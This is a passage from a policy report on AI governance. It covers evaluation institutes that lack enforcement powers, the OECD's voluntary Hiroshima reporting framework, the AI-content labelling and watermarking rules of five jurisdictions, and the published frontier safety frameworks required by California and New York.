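Regulators can still share test reports when there is no pass mark, but developers cannot fail such a test, so the duty produces information without setting a limit. ITIF similarly argues that companies could complete all the paperwork under the Korean act without improving their systems. It proposes that each ministry set measurable outcomes for its own sector and that a national standards institute design the tests. That might fill the gap within South Korea, but if two countries did this separately, their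 pass marks could be incompatible.

### Evaluators without powers

A public authority could act on a worrying test result even without a pass mark, if it had the power to do so. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. It can demand information from a provider, run its own evaluations, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests only the frontier models that companies choose to submit. If it found a dangerous capability, it could publish the finding but could not order the company to change the model.

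Governments set up these institutes to measure and advise, and several postponed the question of developers' duties when they did so. Enforcement powers mostly belong to other bodies, such as existing regulators. Of the 144 bodies that Schwab and colleagues recorded, 48 percent can enforce rules. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four can, and one of those is still a proposal in a Kenyan bill.

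The gap is therefore largely in legal mandate, not technical skill. A government could close it by requiring an existing regulator to respond to its institute's findings, without giving the institute new powers. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and some might stop if a bad result could lead to a regulatory order.

### Guidance that companies obey

A count of binding provisions can understate the pressure on companies. Japan has no binding law in the sample, but its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI includes check sheets with testing requirements for suppliers, including checks before release and after major model updates. A supplier that refuses would presumably lose the contract. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and cited the screening of telecommunications suppliers on national security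 grounds, where the guidance did not need to name its target.

The UAE central bank's guidance note on AI is also formally soft law, but the experts who reviewed the UAE findings say a licensed institution that ignored it would risk its licence. The central bank already supervises these firms and can raise the matter with them at any time, so it does not need a new AI law. But its authority covers only the firms it licenses, so it can press a bank to question its AI supplier but cannot give orders to the foreign developer of the underlying model.

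It is unclear how much this changes the binding share. Schwab and colleagues count 55 recommendations from bodies with enforcement powers. Treating all of them as binding would raise the share from 22 to about 37 percent, and counting Japan's procurement requirements would raise it further. But the evidence of compliance is thin, because the researchers interviewed experts on only three countries (Canada, Chile and Japan) and did not observe companies' behavior.

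Legal form can also overstate force, since South Korea's duties count as binding even during the grace period on fines.

### What the sceptics expect

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that middle powers can do much about frontier developers through regulation. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026), he urges people who work on AI safety to turn from global governance to national interests. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasons, the EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile, and international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over AI development as a strategic imperative. Leicht therefore wants middle powers to concentrate on how people and companies use AI, and to gain leverage by other means. In an interview with Tom Reed, he proposed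 that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years.

Schwab and colleagues report that Chatham House, a British think tank, expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and then only where governments can build on existing institutions. Until then, private firms hold the data on what models can do, rivalry between states prevents binding commitments, and institutions lack enforcement power. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes a similar dependence in supply chains. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined the US-led Pax Silica initiative, and Brookings sees such frameworks as the default when middle powers have not built their own.

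Strict rules in one market may not spread to others. J. Christoph, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply full documentation only to its European customers. This is cheap because the main expense is building the model. The argument is weaker where a rule forces changes to the model itself, as some measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may do.

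Others expect convergence to come through practice, as voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. Schwab and colleagues draw this view from C. Hodes. In a small example from Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and industry at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert the researchers interviewed.

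In the dataset, most of the twenty jurisdictions already do what Leicht recommends, since they place duties mainly on deployers, public bodies, online platforms and supervised firms. That does not prove that they could achieve nothing more. The data also fit part of Chatham House's diagnosis, because few evaluation bodies can enforce anything. But about four in five of the bodies involved existed before they took on AI, so governments would have institutions to build on.

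The data describe a single date, 30 July 2026, so they cannot show whether coordination needs a crisis or whether voluntary practice becomes mandatory over time. The second claim is especially hard to test because the researchers excluded most voluntary commitments by companies. They suggest repeating the exercise after twelve months. A second round could show whether recommendations had become requirements, and whether Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had passed their pending bills, all of which would create binding evaluation duties for providers. Two Chilean experts expect their country's bill to go no further in its present form.

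## A common company report: the Hiroshima reporting framework

Schwab and colleagues left most voluntary commitments by companies out of their count. One of those commitments has produced a common questionnaire, which organisations in eleven countries have answered and the OECD has published. The questionnaire required no new law or treaty. It is a working example of a shared report format, though nobody checks whether the answers are true.

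### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023. That October, its leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include identifying risks, publishing reports, sharing information, securing models and marking AI-generated content. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), traces what followed. In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop tools for monitoring how companies applied the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025.

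Developers helped to shape the framework's questions. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists 17 organisations that contributed, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI. Each participant answers every question and attests that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD publishes each report in full and expects a new one every year.

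### What a company reports

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Two posts on the OECD's blog, OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* and OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, summarise the answers that the first 20 or so organisations gave:

| Section | What the questions cover | What the first reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company defines risks, tests systems and uses outside experts | Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards |
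| Risk management and security | Protection of data, privacy and the model itself | All participants described several layers of safeguards |
| Transparency | Published information on capabilities, limits, test results and training data | Consumer companies published documentation, while business suppliers mostly informed clients through contracts |
| Governance and incidents | Who oversees risk, how staff learn the rules, and how the company shares news of incidents | Most companies had added AI to their general risk management or set up a separate structure for it |
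| Content provenance | How users learn that they are dealing with AI or its output | Notices were common, but few firms outside the largest used watermarks |
| Safety research | Spending and partnerships | Investment was growing, often in partnership with governments and universities |
| Human and global interests | Projects in fields such as health, education and climate | Examples included AI tools for diagnosing tuberculosis |

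Much of the questionnaire covers transparency and testing. It mentions audits only as one kind of outside expertise. None of the 39 questions covers redress, so a company could answer them all without explaining how a person harmed by its system can seek a remedy.

The answers vary widely in detail. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 30 of the 39 answers only send the reader to other pages on the company's website. The answer on pre-release testing, for example, is "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub", followed by directions to the right menu. In the few specific answers, Anthropic reports, for instance, that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that, and that it publishes documentation "with each model release".

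The referenced pages may be more informative than anything a company would write in a form. But the company can change them at any time, so the OECD's copy does not preserve what Anthropic told the public in April 2025 about its testing.

### The first round

Nineteen organisations had reported by the end of April 2025, and 25 by the end of the year. They included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, several Japanese telecommunications companies, a German consultancy and a South Korean preparatory school.

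*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest outside assessment. It is based on 24 of these reports, a survey of 110 people who work on AI, and interviews with some of those involved. Brookings published the study and receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports. One of its researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models.

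Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not separate current practices from plans. A reader could therefore learn that two companies red-team their chatbots, but not which chatbot is harder to misuse. Large developers had the most to report, but some gave less detail in the form than smaller firms and relied on links to their own publications.

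The design of the questions was partly to blame. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a yes and a general description. Several participants also told Ema and colleagues that they did not know what some questions were for, or whether to write about one model or the whole company.

Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped design the questionnaire had answered it by then. Meta and Mistral AI were among those that had not. Other companies could not take part, because the OECD accepts reports only from places that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD's AI recommendation. This rule excludes China. Bogen and colleagues point out that it also excluded 13 countries whose governments had formally backed the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the UAE.

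### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. Respondents now state whether they develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems, and each question is marked with the roles it applies to. Many questions have both tick boxes and space for an explanation. The tick boxes make it possible to count how many organisations report a practice, which was hard to do with 60 pages of free text.

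The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* also covers new subjects. Companies that use AI agents, which can plan and act with tools on their own, indicate whether they limit what the agents may do, require human approval for sensitive actions and keep logs. Developers describe at what point they would consider a severe risk "unreasonable". Other questions come from commitments developers made at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, such as testing models in under-represented languages.

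Tick-box answers are easy to count, but a company can tick a box after doing very little. A company that hired two outside testers for an afternoon could tick "independent third-party red teaming" as truthfully as one that hired fifty for a month. The most useful additions are probably those an outsider can check. For example, respondents must indicate whether a government AI safety institute took part in their risk evaluations, and the institute could confirm or deny their answer.

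More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, according to OECD (2026). By 30 November, however, fewer than half of those on the pledge list appeared in the OECD's list of version 2.0 reports. Amazon and Mistral AI were among those missing. By contrast, all 13 companies that Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists as committing to the first version at its February 2025 launch had reported by the end of October 2025. Organisations that have not yet reported on the new version still have time, because the OECD has moved the deadline for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027.

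The new version did reach different organisations. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, and French companies, including the Paris public transport operator RATP, submitted nine of the 31 reports that arrived between June and September. No French organisation had reported in 2025. This suggests that a host government can recruit participants, although the French companies are mostly small firms and deployers, not developers of frontier models.

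The OECD has begun to publish its findings from those 31 reports. *Inside AI risk management*, from November 2026, introduces the new round, and *Governing agentic AI*, from 1 December, gives the first detailed results. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software an agent can reach.

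That last figure matters because how dangerous an agent is depends heavily on what it can access. A model that drafts harmless emails can do damage if somebody connects it to a payment system. One firm with fewer than ten employees reported that it checks what other software each of its AI tools can reach and what the tool could do without human involvement. Its answer includes more detail about method than many of the references large developers gave in 2025.

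These figures reflect what organisations report, not necessarily what they do. Because reporting is voluntary and companies with weak controls have good reason not to take part, the figures cannot show how common such practices are across the industry.

### Overlap with the EU's AI Act

A common report saves the most work if it overlaps with what the law already requires. The French centre for AI safety, CeSIA, compared the version 2.0 questions with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Bridging frameworks*, a post on the OECD's blog, EU requirements cover the subjects of 80 percent of the questions, and 58 percent of those questions align strongly or partly with the requirements. Together, these figures imply that about 46 percent of the whole questionnaire aligns strongly or partly with EU requirements.

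Some of the gap exists because two of the seven sections concern safety research and projects for the public good, neither of which the AI Act requires a developer to fund. The unit of reporting also differs, since the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to individual models above a computing threshold, while most first-round Hiroshima reports described a company. Finally, the Hiroshima report is voluntary and public, whereas a provider under the AI Act must produce its evidence but may have to show it only to the regulator.

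A company that has prepared its evidence for the EU can reuse much of it in a Hiroshima report, as the CeSIA researchers argue. But submitting a Hiroshima report to the EU's AI Office does not by itself meet any EU duty. The OECD warns participants that reporting "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

### Is an unverified report worth having?

Supporters argue that the framework gives governments comparable information without waiting for legislation. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* likens the reports to the standard risk disclosures that large financial institutions make, which governments can aggregate and compare. However, the Hiroshima questionnaire sets the subjects and lets each company choose its own measurements, whereas banks report specified figures, calculated by set methods, to supervisors who can punish them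 for errors.

Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, contributed to both versions of the framework's questionnaire and has reported in both rounds. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, argues in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that fragmented regulation is a primary hurdle to responsible adoption of AI and that companies need a common framework and language. A company that sells in dozens of countries would naturally prefer one form to many, so her account is good evidence of why such companies take part, but much weaker evidence that the reports make anyone safer.

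The OECD estimates that the pilot of version 2.0 took only three to four hours to complete, depending on how much information an organisation already had. Some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed about the first version only had to reorganise published material, but others had to gather new information, and several Japanese companies struggled to coordinate their departments. Many interviewees considered that coordination a benefit in itself because it made teams agree on who was responsible for what. This coordination may be the framework's most solid achievement so far, and it does not depend on anyone outside the company reading the report.

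The objections concern what happens after a company submits its answers. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible place, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The only penalty is removal from the web page listing participants, which the OECD may impose if an organisation gives false information, acts against its own report or goes more than a year without a new one. SoftBank and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, last reported in April 2025, so both could already be removed under the one-year rule.

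A false public statement can still have consequences elsewhere, for instance under consumer protection law. But someone would first have to discover it was false, and vague answers make that unlikely.

Participants have also resisted comparison, although it was one of the framework's original aims. When Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking of reports to a meeting of companies and officials, some participants objected strongly. They argued, reasonably, that a ranking could punish a company for admitting a weakness and reward one that kept quiet. But customers and governments cannot use the reports to choose between suppliers without some way of telling good practice from bad.

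Political support has been steady but mild. G7 leaders drew on the Hiroshima process in their June 2025 plan for AI adoption, and their ministers noted "the interest in its continued uptake" that December. According to CAIDP, 66 countries and regions had joined a group of governments backing the process by March 2026. None of this obliges a company to report. CAIDP, which belongs to the process's community of partners, calls the reports a meaningful step but has urged the G7 to turn the principles behind them into enforceable law.

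### What a regulator would need

A regulator could not base a decision on most current reports. Suppose an official wants to know whether a hospital can safely use a chatbot built on a particular model. The developer's report may show that the company tests its models, but the official needs the version tested, the date, the method, the number of attempts and the failures. The report would have to include these details or link to a copy that the developer cannot change.

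Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies add measurements, separate existing practices from planned ones, and disclose which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who did it and what they found. They also recommend that companies update the report after a major change or incident instead of once a year, and that the OECD set a minimum level of detail for the questions that now get vague answers. These steps would give a verifier something definite to check, though they would not ensure that the answers are true, and outside verification has difficulties of its own.

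The regulator would also need the power to demand the records behind a company's answer and to act if those records did not support it. The OECD can request supporting material that is not public, but it has no authority over the companies. Laws that require developers to publish their safety measures can give a regulator that authority, but only where legislatures have passed them.

Public purchasing is a quicker route. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments backing the process could count a meaningful report in a supplier's favour. A ministry could go further and write selected answers into the contract, so that a false statement about testing would be a breach. Japan's purchasing guideline already contains testing requirements for suppliers of generative AI, and a Hiroshima report could provide part of the evidence that a supplier meets them. Companies might respond by making their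 public answers vaguer, so the ministry would have to specify the detail it wanted. It would also have no influence over developers that did not want its business.

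## Labels on AI-generated content in China, the EU, South Korea, India and California

China, the EU, South Korea, India and California all have binding rules on labels for AI-generated content. All five sets of rules took effect within a single year, even though these governments disagree about free speech, privacy and the role of the state. The rules leave companies less freedom than the Hiroshima questionnaire, which they can answer vaguely without breaking any law. A label is also easier to check than a company's account of its own testing, because anyone with the right software can inspect the file.

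The labelling rules in these five jurisdictions respond to the worry that people can no longer tell AI output from human work, which Giardini and colleagues call the "resemblance concern". The rules differ in who must act and in the penalties for noncompliance.

### What the five laws require

| | Who must label | Visible mark | Hidden mark | Start | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generators, platforms and users who post | Where content could confuse the public | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | 1 September 2025 | Left to other laws |
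| EU | Generators (hidden marks) and professional users (visible marks) | On deep fakes and some text about public matters | On images, video, audio and text | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older generators | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| South Korea | Companies that develop AI or offer AI services | On output that is hard to tell from reality | Accepted for other output, with a notice to the user | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
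| India | Platforms that offer generation tools, and large social networks | On realistic images, video and audio | Permanent metadata or a similar marker | 20 February 2026 | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
| California | Generators with over a million monthly users | Generators must offer it as an option | On images, video and audio | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |

China's rules involve the most parties. Under the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), the service that generates an image adds the labels, and platforms check the metadata (information stored inside the file) of uploaded images for a hidden label. If a platform finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the user declares that AI was involved, it tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If it only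 detects traces of AI, it marks the content as suspected AI-generated content. A user can ask the generating service for a copy without a visible label, but the service must first explain the user's own duty to label, and it must keep logs for at least six months.

In the EU, providers of generators must put machine-readable marks in their output. Deployers must visibly disclose deep fakes, meaning realistic images, sound or video that would falsely appear authentic, and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. People who use AI only privately are not deployers. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, and artistic or satirical works need only a disclosure that does not spoil them. Standard editing is also exempt, and the European Commission (2026) gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. Content in circulation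 before 2 August 2026 needs no mark, according to the law firm COBALT.

South Korea requires companies, not the users of their services, to label AI-generated content. Realistic output needs a label that users can clearly recognise, though creative works may carry it less obtrusively. For other output, such as a cartoon, a machine-readable mark is enough if the company also tells the user at least once that AI made it.

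India's rules cover only audio and visual content that appears real and that people are likely to mistake for a genuine person or event, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. The rules exclude text and good-faith edits such as colour adjustment. Social networks with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answer, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) explains.

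California's AI Transparency Act also requires providers of large AI generators to offer a free tool that detects content made by their own systems. The act does not cover text, and it exempts services that offer only films, games or similar material that users did not make. In October 2025 legislators delayed the act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. From January 2027, these platforms must show users the origin data they find in a file, and they may not knowingly remove it.

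The penalties vary more than the duties. The maximum EU fine, reported by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), could reach billions of euros for the largest companies. South Korea's fines are far smaller, and its ministry has postponed them with the stated aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Indian platforms may have more to lose than a fine, because a platform that fails to verify users' declarations risks losing its statutory protection from liability for what users post (Raghuvanshi, *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified*). China's Measures contain no fines of their own, so the penalty for a breach depends on which older law the regulator applies.

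### How the marks work

A visible label is text, an icon or a sound that people notice without a tool. China's mandatory technical standard, available in English in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, is unusually exact. The text on an image must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, and sit at an edge or corner. Its height must be at least 5 percent of the image's shortest side. Audio can carry a short-long-short-short rhythm, Morse code for "AI".

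The EU does not set a specific size for visible labels. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for the capital letters "AI" as the main visual element, large enough for people to notice. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Visible labels survive compression and screenshots, but anyone can remove them by cropping the corner or painting over the letters.

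Signed metadata carries more information. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The generator writes statements about the file, such as the time of creation and the software that made it. A standard field records that a trained model produced the content.
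2. It calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the content changes.
3. It bundles the statements with the hash and signs the bundle with a private key that only the signer holds.
4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and checks the signature. If either check fails, somebody has altered the file or the record.

When an editing program that supports the standard changes the image, it adds a new signed record that refers to the old one. A photograph with an AI-generated sky can therefore carry its whole history. But a valid signature proves only who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, not that the signer told the truth.

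Signed metadata is also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites discard metadata when they compress uploads. People can easily strip or replace it too (Collomosse, 2024). A file that has lost its metadata looks like one that never had any, so a missing record does not show that a picture is real.

Watermarks avoid this problem because they are part of the content itself. A simple image watermark starts with a secret pattern of pluses and minuses, one for each pixel. The generator makes each "plus" pixel one step brighter, on the usual scale of 256 steps, and each "minus" pixel one step darker, a change too small to see. To find the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by its plus or minus and adds up the results. In an unmarked image of a million pixels, the pluses and minuses mostly cancel out. If brightness typically varies by 50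 steps, the total will usually be within about 50,000 of zero. The watermark adds one for each pixel, which raises the total by a million, or 20 times that amount. Modern systems use neural networks trained to add and detect more complex patterns.

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, points out that the watermark can survive cropping, added noise and screenshots because it is spread across the whole picture. But an attacker can remove it by running the picture through another AI model that redraws it slightly differently, or can copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

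Text has no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to affect the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually has several good candidates. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token split the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, and the model leans towards green. A detector with the key counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a text of T tokens with G green ones gets the score

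z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2).

Ordinary text scores around zero. A text of 200 tokens with 140 green ones scores 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. The same proportion in a text of 20 tokens, 14 green ones, would happen by chance about 6 percent of the time, so short texts cannot carry a reliable mark. Paraphrasing also weakens the mark. If somebody replaced half of the 200 tokens, at most about 120 would be green, and an unmarked text would reach that count about three times in a thousand.

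A study for the European Commission (2026) found that no technique for marking images and video offers a complete solution in every context. The EU code therefore requires at least two layers for most content, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Because text watermarks are less reliable, companies may restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists and researchers.

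China requires a visible label and metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC", but leaves watermarks optional. Yu Yonghe, who heads the technology bureau of China's internet regulator, explained in a February 2026 article that many small websites lacked the technical capacity for watermarks. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* contains a full translation. The Chinese scheme is cheaper but easier to defeat, since taking a screenshot and cropping out the label removes both mandatory marks.

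### One image in five places

Suppose an advertising agency uses a popular generator to make a realistic picture of a real railway station under floodwater. The generator offers its service in all five places, and the agency posts the picture on large social networks in each of them. The rules suggest that its marks would fare as follows:

| Mark | China | EU | South Korea | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
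| "AI-generated" in a corner | Required | Required of the agency | Required | Required | The user's choice |
| Signed C2PA metadata | No substitute for the AIGC field | First layer under the code | Optional extra | Probably sufficient as the hidden mark | Probably sufficient with the right details |
| AIGC metadata field | Required | Not enough, as it needs no signature | Optional extra | Possibly sufficient | Not enough, as it lacks the date and software version |
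| Invisible watermark | Encouraged | Second layer under the code | Optional extra | Useful backup | Useful backup |

The agency could probably use one visible label in every market, though it might want to change the language. A large "AI" followed by the word for "generated", in letters of the size that China requires, would include both elements of the Chinese label and the main element of the EU design.

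The hidden marks overlap less. A C2PA record that lists the provider, the software and its version, the time and a unique number would cover most of what the EU, India and California ask for. A watermark would provide the EU's second layer and help meet India's demand for permanent markers and California's demand for marks that are very hard to remove. The generator would also have to write the AIGC field for China.

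A file can hold both a Chinese metadata label and a C2PA record, but the two can interfere with each other. Chinese platforms must add their own name or code to the metadata when they label a post. This changes the file, so a C2PA check will normally fail unless the signer left that field out of the hash or the platform signs a new record. A picture shared from a Chinese network to a European one could therefore have an invalid signature even if everyone had obeyed the law.

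Anyone can read C2PA records with public software, but each company's watermark needs its own detector, so a journalist who receives the flood picture without metadata might have to try a dozen tools. Companies that sign the EU code must therefore adopt a shared solution by 2 February 2027. This can be a common way to query each other's detectors, a readable marker in the content that shows which detector to use, a joint detection service, or something equally effective.

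### Evidence on compliance

The largest published figures come from China. According to Yu, major generators there had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content within four months, and platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million. The regulator supplied these totals without a count of unlabelled content, so readers cannot calculate a compliance rate from them. In a survey by a Chinese standards body one month after the start, 76.4 percent of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60 percent thought the labels helped them identify AI content.

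Independent tests elsewhere were less encouraging, though they predated the EU and Californian duties. Bram Rijsbosch, Gijs van Dijck and Konrad Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators for their 2025 paper *Missing the Mark*. Only 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marks, and 18 percent had visible labels for deep fakes.

Platforms did no better. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social networks, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real. The same month Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled about 30 percent of its 516 test posts. Even if a generator marks everything it makes, most viewers may therefore not learn that the content is AI-generated. China and India already impose duties on platforms, and California will in January.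 The EU code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

More generators probably mark their images now. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part of the code on hidden marks, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Midjourney, a popular image generator, and the Chinese company ByteDance are not on the list. According to the Commission, they must still obey the AI Act, but each national authority will judge their methods individually.

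Even for signatories, the code (Bontcheva et al.) requires only "low error rates" and sets no numerical threshold. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own benchmarks. If a detector wrongly flagged only one in every thousand genuine pictures as AI-generated, a network receiving 100 million genuine pictures a day would still mislabel 100,000 of them daily.

The laws are also much less effective for openly available models, because people can run these on their own computers and switch off the watermark. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to do this, so labels are likely to work best on content that was not meant to mislead.

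### Labels and control of speech

Governments can use the same label for very different ends, which is a serious objection to a common one. Yu presents China's system as a defence against fraud and disinformation, and as a way to protect national security and foster "a clean and upright cyberspace". The hidden label contains the provider's name or code and a unique number for each item. A provider that keeps account records could match that number to a person, which would make an AI-generated caricature of an official easier to trace than one drawn by hand. If a platform wrongly marked a genuine photograph of a protest as "suspected" AI content, it could discredit the picture without deleting it.

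Similar concerns apply in India, a democracy. The amendments that introduced labels there also cut the time platforms have to obey a takedown order from 36 hours to three. Where the law requires it, platforms must give complainants or the authorities the identity of users who break the rules.

Similar laws abroad can lend legitimacy to labelling systems. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* quotes Jin Bo, an official at a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security, who calls labelling an international norm and cites the EU's AI Act.

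Supporters of a common standard can reply that countries may share a format without using it in the same ways. C2PA's rules allow people to remove some sensitive metadata. The EU code encourages companies to keep personal data separate from the AI mark and rejects any general duty to log prompts. California bars detection tools from revealing personal data about the user. But World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that companies could override the standard's privacy guidance in practice.

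The reply is convincing for a mark that records only that AI made or changed a file, but weaker for the unique identifiers that China, India and California all require. A viewer needs to know that the flood picture is synthetic, not which account produced it. A common minimum could therefore leave out the identifier and still give the public most of the benefit. Investigators of fraud or abuse would lose a useful lead, so some governments would probably keep the requirement in their own laws.

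### Why agreement came more easily here

Labels are a relatively small burden on developers, because a company can mark its model's output and still release the model with the same abilities. Governments also do not have to agree on which content is harmful or how much risk is acceptable, since a harmless picture and a malicious one can carry the same mark. Deciding what counts as passing a safety test raises both questions.

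Existing institutions also helped. Neither China nor India had to build a new regulator, because China extended its rules on algorithms and synthetic media and India amended its rules for internet platforms. This fits the pattern in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, where duties mostly fall on parties that governments already supervise. Regulators can check many labels without access to a developer's models or trade secrets. Technology companies had also begun to build a common metadata standard before most of these laws existed, and they have an interest in avoiding five incompatible standards.

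The governments also had different motives for adopting labels. The EU wants to reduce deception, India wants platforms to act faster against abuse, and China wants traceability as well as protection from fraud. Because each could act for its own reasons, the laws were easier to pass, but the governments have less reason to connect their systems. Yu lists mutual recognition of hidden labels between platforms in China as future work, and the EU code's February deadline covers only its signatories. No rule requires European detectors to read the AIGC field or Chinese platforms to accept a C2PA record in its place.

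## Published safety frameworks for the most capable models: the EU, California and New York

A model that labels everything it produces as synthetic may still help someone build a weapon. To address dangers of that kind, lawmakers have turned to safety frameworks, in which developers publish how they assess severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches a set threshold. Companies first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. California now requires the largest developers to publish one and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. In the EU, a developer can use its framework as part of the evidence that it complies with the AI Act.

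### From a promise in Seoul to state law

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Meta and China's Zhipu AI accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, explain how they would stay below them, and hold back any model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* notes that they also promised to tell the public about their risk assessments, test results and safeguards.

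Nobody could enforce these promises. They applied to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", with no computing threshold, so each company could decide which of its models counted. Four developers had made an earlier promise, in 2023, to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a report that three of them had yet to give the UK's institute access by late April 2024. In Tech Monitor (2024), Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would need regulation alongside them.

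California's legislators justified SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly by pointing to the limits of voluntary practice. They wrote that the major developers already publish frameworks, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough (*California SB 53 September 2025*, archived by AGORA, 2025). New York's legislators adopted almost the same wording in the RAISE Act.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Newsom later signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

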